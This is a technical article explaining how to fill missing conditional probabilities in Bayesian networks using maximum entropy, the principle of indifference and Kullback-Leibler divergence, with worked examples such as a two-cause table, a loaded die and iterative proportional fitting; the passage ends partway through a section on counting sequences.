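# Filling in Missing Conditional Probabilities with Maximum Entropy and the Principle of Indifference

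## Incomplete probabilistic models and the rule of equal probabilities

Probabilistic models represent uncertain situations by assigning a probability to each combination of values that a set of variables can take. Doctors use them for diagnosis, and ecologists use them to assess environmental risk. Computing with such a model normally requires a complete set of probabilities, but modellers seldom have one. Some of the numbers come from studies or databases, some come from experts, and the rest are missing. One tradition is to fill the gaps with the distribution that has the greatest entropy (roughly, the one that spreads probability most evenly) among all those that agree with the known numbers. When the modeller knows nothing, this gives every alternative the same probability, which is a much older rule called the principle of indifference.

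### Bayesian networks and their tables

The joint probability of several events is the probability that they all occur. The conditional probability of C given A is the joint probability of A and C divided by the probability of A. If 20 of 100 patients smoke and 8 of those smokers have a cough, the joint probability of smoking and coughing is 0.08, and the conditional probability of a cough given smoking is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. Two events are independent when learning whether one occurred does not change the probability of the other.

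A joint distribution lists the probability of every combination of its variables' values, which is enough to compute any conditional probability among them. But the list can be very long. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. A Bayesian network represents a joint distribution more compactly, using a graph whose arrows connect variables without forming a cycle, and a set of conditional probability tables. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X, and the table for X has one row for each combination of the parents' values. Each row is a probability distribution over the values of X. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the joint probability of any combination. Modellers usually draw the arrows from causes to effects, although the arithmetic doesn't require this.

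*Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) illustrates the idea with five variables, where X₁ and X₂ are parents of X₃, and X₃ is the only parent of X₄ and of X₅. If every variable has two values, the tables hold 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 free numbers, compared with 31 for the full joint distribution.

That saving depends on variables having few parents. If a variable has $s_c$ values and its $n$ parents have $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ values, the number of free probabilities in its table is

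$$(s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_n) \times (s_c - 1).$$

The last factor is $s_c - 1$ because each row must add up to 1, so its final entry follows from the others. The product in front of it grows exponentially with the number of parents. Das, in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, gives the example of a small company whose efficiency depends on staff morale, staff training and managerial expertise. With five levels for each parent, the table has 5³ = 125 rows, and a fourth five-level parent would bring it to 625.

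### Where the gaps come from

Renooij (2001) noted in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* that published results "hardly ever match" the conditional probabilities that a network requires. One common mismatch is that researchers report how often an effect accompanies one cause, averaged over everything else that varied in their sample, while the network's probability table has a separate row for each combination of causes.

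A recent medical model has a gap of this kind. In *Deep probabilistic logic programming for diagnostic reasoning from incomplete information*, Weitkämper, Avila and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate the probability of a stroke from a person's symptoms. For privacy reasons, they used published summary figures instead of patient records. Their source showed which symptoms occurred together in 900 people with a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode). For a comparison group of 3,854 other people, it gave only the frequency of each symptom, such as 6.3 per cent for sensory symptoms and 4.7 per cent for visual ones, and not how often one person had both. Weitkämper and colleagues therefore treated the symptoms in that group as independent, reasoning that maximum entropy implies independence.

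They also had to fill a second gap in the data. The survey had asked the comparison group about facial palsy and speech trouble in a single question, and 1.0 per cent had answered yes. The model required a figure for each symptom, so they split the total evenly and gave each 0.5 per cent. This is reasonable without further information, but it may be inaccurate, since speech trouble was about twice as common as facial palsy among the stroke patients in the same source (49 against 23 per cent).

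Estimating probabilities from a database can also leave gaps. The simplest way to estimate a row is to take all the cases with that row's combination of parent values and count how often each value of the child occurs. If the combination occurs only a handful of times, the estimate is unstable, and if it never occurs, the calculation is zero divided by zero. *Fitting the parameters of a Bayesian network*, part of the documentation for bnlearn, a package for the statistical language R, explains that the program marks the entries in the latter case as not available unless the user switches on an option that replaces them with a uniform distribution. This option can fill dozens of rows with equal probabilities at once.

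The remaining source is experts, and modellers rely on them heavily. Drury and colleagues cite a review of Bayesian networks for environmental risk assessment in which 18 of the 69 models with a stated source for their numbers relied on expert judgement alone, and another 41 combined it with data. But experts get tired, and Renooij passes on the advice that a session should last no more than an hour, which is little time for a table of 125 rows. Das points out that boredom and fatigue alone will make an expert's criteria drift over a long list, so that answers given far apart become inconsistent. Some rows also describe situations that the expert cannot picture. In the company example, one row describes a workforce with very high morale, very little training and very poor managers, and few people could name such a firm. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision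 Support* (2026) still describes the elicitation of tables as the specific bottleneck that has slowed the use of these networks.

### An effect with two causes

For example, two independent causes, A and B, might each be present with probability 1/2 and have a common effect, C. One study found that C occurs with probability 0.7 when A is present and 0.3 when A is absent. Another study found the same two probabilities for B. Nobody has studied the causes together, so the four-row table P(C given A, B) is empty.

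These statements make up the modeller's knowledge base, the set of probability statements that any acceptable model has to satisfy. They restrict the table a good deal. Since B is independent of A and present half the time, P(C given A) is the plain average of the two rows in which A is present. Write $t$ for P(C given both causes). Then

$$\frac{t + P(C \text{ given } A \text{ alone})}{2} = 0.7,$$

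so P(C given A alone) = 1.4 − t. The same reasoning with the figures for B gives P(C given B alone) = 1.4 − t. The two rows in which A is absent must average 0.3, so P(C given neither) = 0.6 − (1.4 − t) = t − 0.8.

The remaining figure, P(C given B absent) = 0.3, adds no constraint because the rows above already satisfy it. The figures for A and the figures for B both imply that C has an overall probability of 0.5, so only three of the four equations are independent, and one of the four unknowns stays free.

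The value of t must lie between 0.8 and 1, because probabilities cannot be below 0 or above 1, and P(C given neither) = t − 0.8 would be negative if t were less than 0.8.

| Causes present | P(C), in terms of t | If t = 0.8 | If t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | t | 0.8 | 1 |
| A only | 1.4 − t | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B only | 1.4 − t | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| neither | t − 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

At t = 0.8, the low end of the range, the effect never occurs without a cause, either cause alone produces it with probability 0.6, and adding the other cause raises this only to 0.8. At t = 1, the high end, a single cause raises the probability only from 0.2 to 0.4, but both causes together make the effect certain. The two studies therefore don't determine how the causes interact, and no amount of further data on A alone or B alone would settle it. This matters to anyone who has to act on the model, because a person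 with neither cause might have no chance of C or a one in five chance.

### The principle of indifference

The oldest general recipe for assigning a probability without data is to treat the alternatives as equally probable. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases, where the cases must be ones that we are "equally undecided about". He imagined three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. Someone who does not know which urn is which should assign a probability of 1/3 to drawing a black ball from urn C. On learning that urn A holds white balls, they should raise it to 1/2, because their knowledge has changed even though the urns have not. If the cases are not equally possible, Laplace wrote, one must first determine their respective possibilities, which he counted among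 the most delicate points of the theory.

Laplace used the idea without setting it up as a principle. According to the history *The Principle of Indifference*, Jacques Bernoulli had already reasoned this way in 1713 about balls in an urn, and Johannes von Kries gave the rule its first name, the principle of insufficient reason, in 1886. Keynes (1921) found that name clumsy and called it the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability*. According to his principle, if we know of no reason to assert one of several alternatives rather than another, they all have equal probability relative to our knowledge.

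Keynes thought the rule unsafe in that form, since it leads to contradictions when people divide the same possibilities in different ways, so he restricted it. The relevant evidence must be symmetrical, so that whatever we know about one alternative has a counterpart for each of the others. The alternatives must also be indivisible, meaning that we don't know of any way to split one into further possibilities of the same form as the original. His restriction excludes cases in which the alternatives are simply a proposition and its denial. "This book is red" and "this book is not red" do not get 1/2 each, because "not red" includes black, blue and other colors. Many variables in Bayesian networks have this form (the patient has the symptom or does not), so the habit of writing 0.5 in an empty row for such a variable goes beyond anything Keynes endorsed.

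The mathematics of probability does not supply the rule either. The axioms require probabilities to add up, but they do not determine which admissible numbers to choose. In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2024) observes that indifference is only a heuristic in ordinary probability theory, with no rigorous formulation, though he builds a wider logic in which he can state it precisely.

In the two-cause example, a modeller who applies the rule gives each of the four empty rows a uniform distribution over C's two values, which puts 0.5 in every row. P(C given A) then comes out at 0.5, which contradicts the value of 0.7 already in the knowledge base. Correcting a single row does not help, since the row for both causes has to lie between 0.8 and 1 whatever the other rows contain. Keynes's conditions would have prevented the mistake, because the known figures are evidence that bears unequally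 on C and its absence. But they would also have left the table empty, because the principle gives no number where it does not apply.

In most real gaps, the modeller knows something, but not enough to determine a single distribution. A usable rule must choose among the distributions consistent with the knowledge base, and it should give the same result as the principle of indifference when the knowledge base is empty.

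### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

To make such a choice one needs a measure of how far a distribution is from settling the question. Entropy, which comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, is the standard one. For a distribution with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where a state with probability 0 contributes 0. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. Another base would change the unit and nothing else.

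If a variable has two states with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the first contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.360 and the second 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.521, so the entropy is 0.881 bits. At 0.9 and 0.1 it falls to 0.469 bits, and at 1 and 0 it is zero because the outcome is certain. It is greatest, at 1 bit, when both probabilities are 0.5. For any number of states, entropy is greatest when all of them are equally probable. A person who maximises entropy and knows only that a die has six faces will therefore treat it as fair, as *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) points out, so the principle of indifference is a special case of maximising entropy. When the knowledge base is not empty, the maximum-entropy distribution is the one with the greatest entropy among those that satisfy the knowledge base. Finding it is a constrained optimisation problem.

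The second measure compares two distributions. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it for the statistical problem of discriminating between populations. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution $p$ from a reference distribution $q$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference is (0.9, 0.1) and the new distribution is (0.7, 0.3). The first state contributes 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.9) = −0.254 and the second 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.1) = 0.475, for a total of 0.222 bits (summed before rounding). With the roles reversed, the total is 0.168 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense because it depends on which distribution is the reference. If the reference gives some state a probability of zero and the new distribution does not, the divergence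 is infinite. Minimising divergence therefore never gives a positive probability to a state that has zero probability in the reference, as long as a distribution at finite divergence is available.

When the reference is the uniform distribution over n states, the divergence equals log₂ n − H(p). For (0.7, 0.3), this is 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits. Since log₂ n is fixed, the distribution with the least divergence from the uniform one also has the greatest entropy.

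This makes it easy to confuse filling a gap with revising. In the two-cause example the modeller is filling a gap, choosing an admissible value for t where there was none before. Suppose instead that a full survey had once put t at 0.85, giving rows of 0.85, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, and that a new study then finds that C occurs with probability 0.75 when A is present and 0.25 when A is absent, instead of 0.7 and 0.3, while the figures for B stay the same. The modeller must now revise the old table, because it no longer satisfies the knowledge base. Many other tables do (t can now lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1), and it seems sensible to pick one close to the old numbers, because those were based on evidence. One way to do this is to minimise divergence from the old distribution. Formally, filling a gap is the same operation with a uniform distribution as the starting point. But that uniform distribution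 is not based on evidence, so a good argument for staying near earlier, evidence-based probabilities is not by itself an argument for staying near equal ones.

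## How entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence pick one distribution

Maximising entropy and minimising divergence both mean searching among the distributions that satisfy the knowledge base. The solution has a simple form when the knowledge base consists of ordinary probability statements, because each statement is a linear equation in the unknown joint probabilities.

### Writing the knowledge base as linear equations

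Two yes-or-no variables, A and B, have four joint probabilities. Writing $\bar{B}$ for "not B", the statement P(A) = 0.3 becomes $P(A,B) + P(A,\bar{B}) = 0.3$, which is already linear. A conditional probability is a ratio of unknowns, but multiplying by the denominator removes the ratio. The statement P(B given A) = q becomes $P(A,B) = q\,[P(A,B) + P(A,\bar{B})]$, or

$$(1-q)\,P(A,B) - q\,P(A,\bar{B}) = 0.$$

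Since q is a known number, this equation is linear too. It requires a function f to have an expected value of zero, where f is 1 − q if A and B both hold, −q if A holds without B, and 0 if A fails. In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, van Fraassen (1981) uses the same function with q added to every value. He points out that conditions on expected values are the most general of the usual kinds, since fixed probabilities, odds and conditional probabilities can all be written this way.

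The equation also holds for any q if P(A) = 0. *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* (Lukasiewicz, 2013) counts a conditional statement as satisfied when its condition has probability zero. This case seldom matters in practice, because the maximum-entropy distribution gives zero probability only to states that the constraints exclude.

Ranges are also easy to handle, since "P(B given A) lies between 0.6 and 0.8" becomes two linear inequalities. An independence constraint is nonlinear because P(A, B) = P(A)P(B) multiplies unknowns together.

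This difference matters because linear equations and inequalities define a convex set, meaning that if two distributions satisfy them, so does any mixture of the two. Mixing can destroy independence. For example, A and B are trivially independent in a distribution where both are certain to occur, and also in one where both are certain not to occur. In an equal mixture of these two distributions, A occurs exactly when B does, so they are perfectly correlated.

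### The exponential solution

Suppose there are n states with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, and m constraints, where constraint k requires the function $f_k$ to have the expected value $b_k$. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier λ to each constraint and adds the constraints to the quantity that we want to maximise:

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \lambda_0\Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big) + \sum_k \lambda_k\Big(\sum_i p_i f_k(i) - b_k\Big).$$

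The term with $\lambda_0$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Natural logarithms keep the derivatives simple. At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each $p_i$ must be zero, so

$$-\ln p_i - 1 + \lambda_0 + \sum_k \lambda_k f_k(i) = 0.$$

Solving for $p_i$, and collecting everything that does not depend on i into a constant Z, gives

$$p_i = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(i)\Big).$$

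The last step is to find multiplier values that satisfy the constraints. If there are no constraints, the exponent is zero in every state and all states are equally probable. Otherwise, each constraint contributes one factor to a state's probability. If the constraints rule out a state, as P(B given A) = 1 rules out A without B, that state gets probability zero and the formula applies to the remaining states.

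There is only one such maximum. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, which is always negative, so the entropy of a mixture of two different distributions is greater than the same mixture of their entropies. If two admissible distributions tied for the greatest entropy, their average would also be admissible, because the admissible set is convex, and would have more entropy than either, so neither could be the maximum. The same reasoning rules out local maxima where a search could get stuck. *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (2013) notes that the only requirement is that the constraints be consistent. Adding an independence condition removes this guarantee, since the admissible set may no longer be convex.

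### A loaded die

The standard illustration is a die problem that the physicist E. T. Jaynes made famous. *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (Yu, 2025) works through a version in which someone learns that a die's expected roll is 5 and knows nothing else about the die. A fair die's expected roll is 3.5.

The only constraint is on the mean, so f(i) = i and the solution is $p_i = x^i/Z$, with x standing for $e^{\lambda}$. Each face is x times as probable as the face below it. A mean of 5 requires $\sum_i (i-5)x^i = 0$. Dividing by x and rearranging gives

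$$x^5 = x^3 + 2x^2 + 3x + 4,$$

whose only positive solution is about 1.877. The probabilities are then:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |

The entropy of this distribution is 1.97 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for a fair die. Many other distributions have a mean of 5. For example, a die that shows only 4, 5 and 6, each a third of the time, has an entropy of only 1.58 bits. It rules out the three low faces, which knowing the mean does not justify.

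The regular progression from face to face comes from the form of the constraint and is not a finding about the die. A real die with a weight behind one face could have the same mean but quite different probabilities. A thousand recorded rolls would provide estimates to use in place of the calculated probabilities.

### Starting from an earlier distribution

When an earlier distribution r exists, the modeller minimises $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/r_i)$ instead. The derivation goes through with one change, an extra term $\ln r_i$, and the solution is

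$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(i)\Big).$$

The formula multiplies each old probability by a correction that depends on the constraints. Two familiar rules for updating probabilities are special cases of this formula.

To see this, divide the states into cells, such as "smokers" and "non-smokers". The divergence then splits into two parts:

$$D(p\,\|\,r) = \sum_S p(S)\ln\frac{p(S)}{r(S)} + \sum_S p(S)\,D\big(p(\cdot\text{ given }S)\,\|\,r(\cdot\text{ given }S)\big).$$

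If the new information consists of probabilities for the cells, it determines the first sum. The second sum is zero when the probabilities within each cell keep their old proportions and positive otherwise. Minimising the divergence therefore rescales each cell to its new total and keeps the proportions inside it. This is Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for evidence that changes probabilities without making anything certain. If there are only two cells, E and its complement, and the new information gives E probability 1, the same operation is ordinary conditioning on E. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, describe a hierarchy in which divergence minimisation generalises Jeffrey's rule, which in turn generalises conditioning.

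In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 patients smoke and 8 of the smokers cough. Suppose 8 of the 80 non-smokers cough too, so the probability of a cough is 0.16. A doctor then gets evidence that raises the probability that a particular patient smokes from 0.2 to 0.5. The rate of coughing remains 0.4 among smokers and 0.1 among non-smokers, so the new probability of a cough is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

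Some measures of distance don't single out this answer. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) considers a rule that raises the probability of one proposition to a set threshold. The sum of the absolute differences between old and new probabilities doesn't distinguish this rule from its rivals, but the rule minimizes Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the patient example, Jeffrey's rule changes the four joint probabilities by 0.6 in total. Giving the whole additional 0.3 to smokers who cough, and none to smokers who don't, also changes them by 0.6, although the evidence had nothing to do with coughing. The divergence is 0.32 bits for Jeffrey's rule and 0.52 bits for the alternative.

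Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, carry out the derivation for statistical data. They begin with a joint distribution over an unknown quantity θ and data x. Observing the value X imposes a constraint for every possible value of x, since X now has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. Each constraint gets its own multiplier. When they solve for the multipliers, the new distribution of θ is the old distribution of θ given X, which is Bayes' rule. If the observation is itself uncertain, the same steps lead to Jeffrey's rule. They credit P. M. Williams with obtaining the result for Bayes' rule much earlier.

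*Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) disputes the importance of this agreement. Someone who uses Jeffrey's rule must first judge that the evidence leaves the proportions within each cell unchanged. If the doctor suspected smoking because she heard the patient cough, the proportions would change and the rule would give the wrong answer. Minimising divergence keeps the proportions automatically, without that judgement. The paper also cites a case in which new information puts only lower bounds on probabilities, and the natural extension of Jeffrey's rule then need not minimise divergence. It concludes that the two methods coincide by "a fluke". This objection does not affect the algebra above, but it weakens the inference that a method can be trusted elsewhere because it agrees with conditioning where conditioning applies.

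### What a new conditional probability does to its condition

Neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule applies directly when the new information is a conditional probability. Suppose the old distribution has P(A) = a and P(B given A) = p, and the modeller now requires P(B given A) = q. Minimising the divergence from the old distribution then changes P(A) as well.

The constraint involves three cells: A with B, A without B, and not-A. By the argument for Jeffrey's rule, the proportions inside these cells stay as they were, so only the new probability of A, written a′, remains to be found. The total divergence is

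$$a'\ln\frac{a'}{a} + (1-a')\ln\frac{1-a'}{1-a} + a'D,$$

where D is the divergence of the new conditional probability from the old one:

$$D = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to a′ to zero gives

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = e^{-D}\,\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The odds of A are multiplied by exp(−D), or by 2 to the power −D if D is in bits. Since D is positive whenever q differs from the old value p, the probability of A falls whether q is higher or lower than p. This happens because changing P(B given A) adds the last term, $a'D$, to the total. That term is proportional to the new probability of A, so moving some probability away from A makes it smaller.

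Hartmann and Hahn (2021), in *How to Revise Beliefs from Conditionals*, give the formula in an equivalent form, with an example where P(A) = 0.4 and P(B given A) = 0.6. Raising P(B given A) to 0.9 reduces P(A) to 0.347, and lowering P(B given A) to 0.3 also reduces P(A), to 0.357. They prove that P(B given not-A) never changes, and that raising P(B given A) increases both P(B) and P(A and B) even though P(A) falls.

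Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) point out in *Learning From Conditionals* that P(B given A) = 1 means A never occurs without B, so at q = 1 minimising divergence is the same as conditioning on "not-A or B". This rules out only cases where A is true, so P(A) falls. The formula gives the same result, because D is then ln(1/p) and the odds of A are multiplied by p. In the example above, P(A) falls to 0.286. For values of q strictly between 0 and 1, conditioning on an event in the original space can't give the same result as minimising divergence, and philosophers still argue about whether P(A) should fall, mostly over the case of a lost soldier called Judy Benjamin.

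Gap-filling has the same side effect, with equal probabilities as the old values. Lukasiewicz uses a well-known example in which a burglary may set off an alarm, and the alarm may prompt Mr Holmes's daughter to phone him. Suppose Holmes knows only the probability u that she calls when she hears the alarm. He has no information about how often the alarm sounds, so one might expect 0.5. But the maximum-entropy probability depends on u:

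| P(call given alarm) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(alarm) | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.467 | 0.409 | 0.333 |

A reliable daughter makes the alarm less likely to sound. Lukasiewicz finds this highly counter-intuitive, and it is hard to disagree if u is read as a fact about the daughter. The effect is small when u is close to 0.5, and it disappears if P(alarm) is in the knowledge base, because P(alarm) is then fixed.

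The formula extends to a whole table, where each row belongs to one combination of the parents' values. If every row gets new values, each combination's probability is multiplied by exp(−D) for its row, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. *MCE Reasoning in Recursive Causal Networks* (Wen, 2013) gives a corresponding formula for the individual states of a network of yes-or-no variables. Combinations whose rows change most lose probability to those whose rows change least. Entering a table for an effect can therefore change the probabilities of its causes, unless the knowledge base contains those probabilities.

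### Reading independence off the constraints

The exponential form also reveals which variables the method treats as independent, without any further calculation. Goldman (1987), in *Efficient Methods for Calculating Maximum Entropy Distributions*, gives the example of three variables where the modeller knows the joint distribution of A and B and the joint distribution of B and C. Every constraint contributes a factor that depends only on its own variables, so the solution has the form

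$$P(A,B,C) = \alpha(A,B)\,\beta(B,C).$$

Once B is known, this is a function of A times a function of C, so A and C are independent given B.

Lukasiewicz proves the general version, which uses a graph with a point for each variable and a line between two variables if some statement in the knowledge base mentions both. If every path between two groups of variables passes through a third group, then in the maximum-entropy distribution the first two groups are independent given the third. Variables with no path between them are unconditionally independent.

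In the burglary example, the only statement concerns the alarm and the call, so no line connects the burglary to either. The distribution therefore makes the burglary independent of both, and P(alarm given burglary) equals P(alarm), which is 0.409 when the daughter calls nine times out of ten. Holmes presumably expects a higher probability than that. He could correct this by adding even a rough figure for P(alarm given burglary), which would add a line between the burglary and the alarm.

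The theorem also explains why symptoms are independent in the stroke model of Weitkämper and colleagues, where no constraint linked two symptoms in the comparison group. On their figures, about 0.3 per cent of that group would have both sensory and visual symptoms. If one underlying illness often causes both, the true figure will be higher. Maximum entropy makes the symptoms independent when no figure links them, even without evidence that they are unrelated.

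A line between two variables removes the theorem's guarantee that they are independent, though they may still be independent. A complete table for a common effect adds such a line between its causes. For example, P(C given A and B) = 0.8 involves all three variables, so the graph of constraints has a line between A and B. The graph therefore no longer implies that A and B are independent, even if this was implied by the original Bayesian network.

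### Iterative proportional fitting

For the die, finding the multiplier meant solving one equation. With many constraints, the equations are nonlinear and depend on one another, and the usual approach is to satisfy them in turn. This method, iterative proportional fitting, was first used to estimate the cells of statistical tables from known totals. If the current distribution is $Q_{k-1}$ and a constraint requires a group of variables y to have the distribution R(y), the next distribution is

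$$Q_k(x) = Q_{k-1}(x)\,\frac{R(y)}{Q_{k-1}(y)}.$$

Each step applies Jeffrey's rule. Fitting one constraint usually disturbs the others, so the procedure cycles through them repeatedly. If the constraints are consistent and the starting distribution does not exclude every solution, the procedure converges to the solution with the least divergence from the starting distribution. Starting from the uniform distribution gives the maximum-entropy solution.

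Wen works through a network in which X is the only parent of Y and of Z. (These letters replace his.) P(X) is 0.7. Y has probability 0.4 when X is present and 0.2 when X is absent. Z has probability 0.1 when X is present and 0.8 when X is absent. New evidence then requires P(Y) = 0.33 and P(Z) = 0.95.

| Step | P(X) | P(Y) | P(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7000 | 0.3400 | 0.3100 |
| Fit Z | 0.2602 | 0.2520 | 0.9500 |
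| Fit Y | 0.2761 | 0.3300 | 0.9473 |
| Fit Z again | 0.2743 | 0.3296 | 0.9500 |
| Fit Y again | 0.2743 | 0.3300 | 0.9500 |

Raising P(Z) makes X much less probable, because Z is rare when X is present. This lowers P(Y) to 0.252, so the next step must raise it again. After two rounds, P(X) is within 0.0001 of the exact answer, 0.2744. Wen recommends fitting the constraint with the largest error first. If he had begun with Y in this example, P(X) would have been 0.2900 after one round instead of 0.2761.

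Fitting can also destroy the structure of a Bayesian network. Peng, Ding and colleagues, in *Bayesian Network Revision with probabilistic constraints*, show this with a network of the same shape, but with a constraint on the joint distribution of Y and Z. Ordinary fitting satisfied the constraint at a divergence of 0.1674 from the original network. However, it made Y and Z dependent given X, although the network's arrows require them to be independent given X. When they computed new tables from the fitted distribution and multiplied them together, they got a different distribution that violated the constraint. This happens because a constraint on Y and Z together adds a line to the graph of constraints that connects them without passing through X.

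Their solution, an algorithm called E-IPFP, treats the structure of the network as one more constraint. At the end of each round, it computes a table for each variable given its parents, multiplies the tables together, and continues from the product. In the example, the algorithm converged after 27 rounds to a network that satisfied the constraint. The divergence was 0.5557, more than three times as large as before, and all three tables had changed, including the one for X, even though the constraint did not involve X.

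This solution lacks some of the guarantees of ordinary fitting. The distributions that share a network's structure do not form a convex set, because mixing two of them can destroy the independence that the structure requires, so the standard proof of convergence fails. Peng and colleagues give a separate argument that the process converges, but not that it reaches the closest possible network. They say only that the iterations keep the divergence small "to a degree". If no network with the given arrows can satisfy the constraints, the algorithm eventually alternates between a distribution that has the right structure and one that satisfies the constraints. For such cases they offer a variant that gradually adjusts the constraints.

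### Early expert systems and the cost of computation

Interest in these calculations grew in the 1980s, when builders of expert systems (programs that reproduce a specialist's judgements) had to combine many incomplete probability statements. Cheeseman (1983) proposed maximum entropy for this purpose in *A Method of Computing Generalized Bayesian Probability Values for Expert Systems*. The number of states made the solution hard to compute. Goldman explains that the solution is easy to store, since the multipliers take up no more space than the input data. But checking a single constraint can require a sum over exponentially many states, and an iterative method repeats such sums at every step.

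Cheeseman reorganised the sums to reduce the number of multiplications. Goldman illustrates this with six yes-or-no variables, A to F, and a solution that is a product of four factors, one each for AB, ACD, DE and AEF. One can begin with C, which occurs only in the factor for ACD. Adding up that factor over the two values of C leaves a table for A and D. One then removes D in the same way, which leaves a table for A and E, and continues until no variables remain. Multiplying out every combination directly takes 193 multiplications, while the reorganised calculation takes 21.

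The saving shrinks when the constraints link the variables densely, because the intermediate tables then become large themselves. Goldman proposed collecting additional joint statistics at the outset, chosen so that a direct calculation could replace the iteration. She acknowledged that these statistics may involve more variables than any of the original constraints, and that there may not be enough data to estimate them. Modellers who are filling gaps because they lack data will often have this problem.

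Two later systems, SPIRIT and PIT, offered the approach as general software. Users enter the conditional probabilities they know, and the program completes the distribution by maximising entropy and uses it to answer queries. LEXMED, a system for diagnosing appendicitis, was built on PIT.

No general algorithm is likely to avoid heavy computation in every case. Maung and Paris (1990) observed in *A note on the infeasibility of some inference processes* that a wide class of methods for reasoning under uncertainty is computationally infeasible if widely held conjectures about complexity are true. One source of the difficulty is that a knowledge base can include logical statements by giving them probability 1. Even deciding whether any distribution satisfies a long list of them is as hard as the satisfiability problem of logic, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

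Such results concern the worst case, and knowledge bases in practice are often sparse. Wen's method splits a network into pieces, one for each group of directly related variables. It evaluates fewer states than the number of pieces times the number of states in the largest piece. For 30 yes-or-no variables in 30 pieces of at most four variables each, that is fewer than 480 states, compared with more than a billion for the full joint distribution. The method depends on the network splitting into small pieces, and a single constraint involving twenty variables would bring the count above a million.

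## Arguments that the entropy-maximising distribution is the right one

Defenders of the method have given several reasons why a modeller should prefer the maximum-entropy distribution to the other admissible ones. These reasons rest on quite different premises.

### Adding nothing beyond the constraints

The first argument treats entropy as a measure of uncertainty. Shannon listed three properties that such a measure should have and proved that only entropy has all of them, apart from the choice of unit. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities. It should increase with the number of alternatives when they are all equally probable. And if someone splits a choice into stages, the total uncertainty should be that of the first stage plus the average uncertainty that remains after it.

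For example, three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.459 bits. One could instead learn first whether the most probable outcome occurred and then, if it did not, which of the other two did. The first stage has an entropy of 1 bit. The second has probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so its entropy is 0.918 bits, but it is needed only half the time. The total is again 1 + 0.918/2 = 1.459 bits.

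In 1957 Jaynes went further by arguing that if entropy measures uncertainty, a distribution with less than the maximum entropy the constraints allow expresses knowledge the modeller does not have. The modeller should therefore choose the distribution with the most entropy, which Jaynes called "maximally noncommittal" about the missing information. *Why maximize entropy?* describes the same attitude as not wanting to jump to conclusions. Jaynes was mainly interested in physics. When average energy is the only constraint, the exponential solution is the distribution physicists already used for systems in thermal equilibrium, and he concluded that the usual rules of statistical mechanics could be justified as rules of inference.

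One weakness is that other formulas also measure uncertainty. The quantity 1 − Σp², which is the probability that two independent draws differ, is zero when the outcome is certain and greatest when all states are equally probable. It lacks Shannon's third property (in the example it is 0.611 when calculated directly and 0.722 when calculated in stages), but it isn't obvious that a rule for filling gaps needs that property. The two measures can lead to different distributions. For the loaded die with an expected roll of 5, maximising 1 − Σp² gives ones and twos a probability of zero, while maximising entropy gives them a combined probability of about 6 per cent.

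The word "noncommittal" is also questionable, because any single distribution assigns a definite probability to everything. In the burglary example, maximum entropy gave the alarm a definite probability and made it independent of burglary, which are substantial commitments given that Holmes had no information on either point. A modeller who wanted to add nothing to the constraints could keep all the admissible distributions instead of choosing one.

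### Counting sequences

A second argument reaches the same distribution without any premise about what entropy measures. Suppose a spinner can land on 1, 2 or 3, and 20 spins have added up to 50, an average of 2.5. Only six combinations of ones, twos and threes give this total, but they differ greatly in how many sequences produce them:

| Ones | Twos | Threes | Sequences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
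| 0 | 10 | 10 | 184,756 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 1,511,640 | 17.7% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 3,527,160 | 41.3% |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 2,713,200 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 581,400 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 15,504 | 0.2% |

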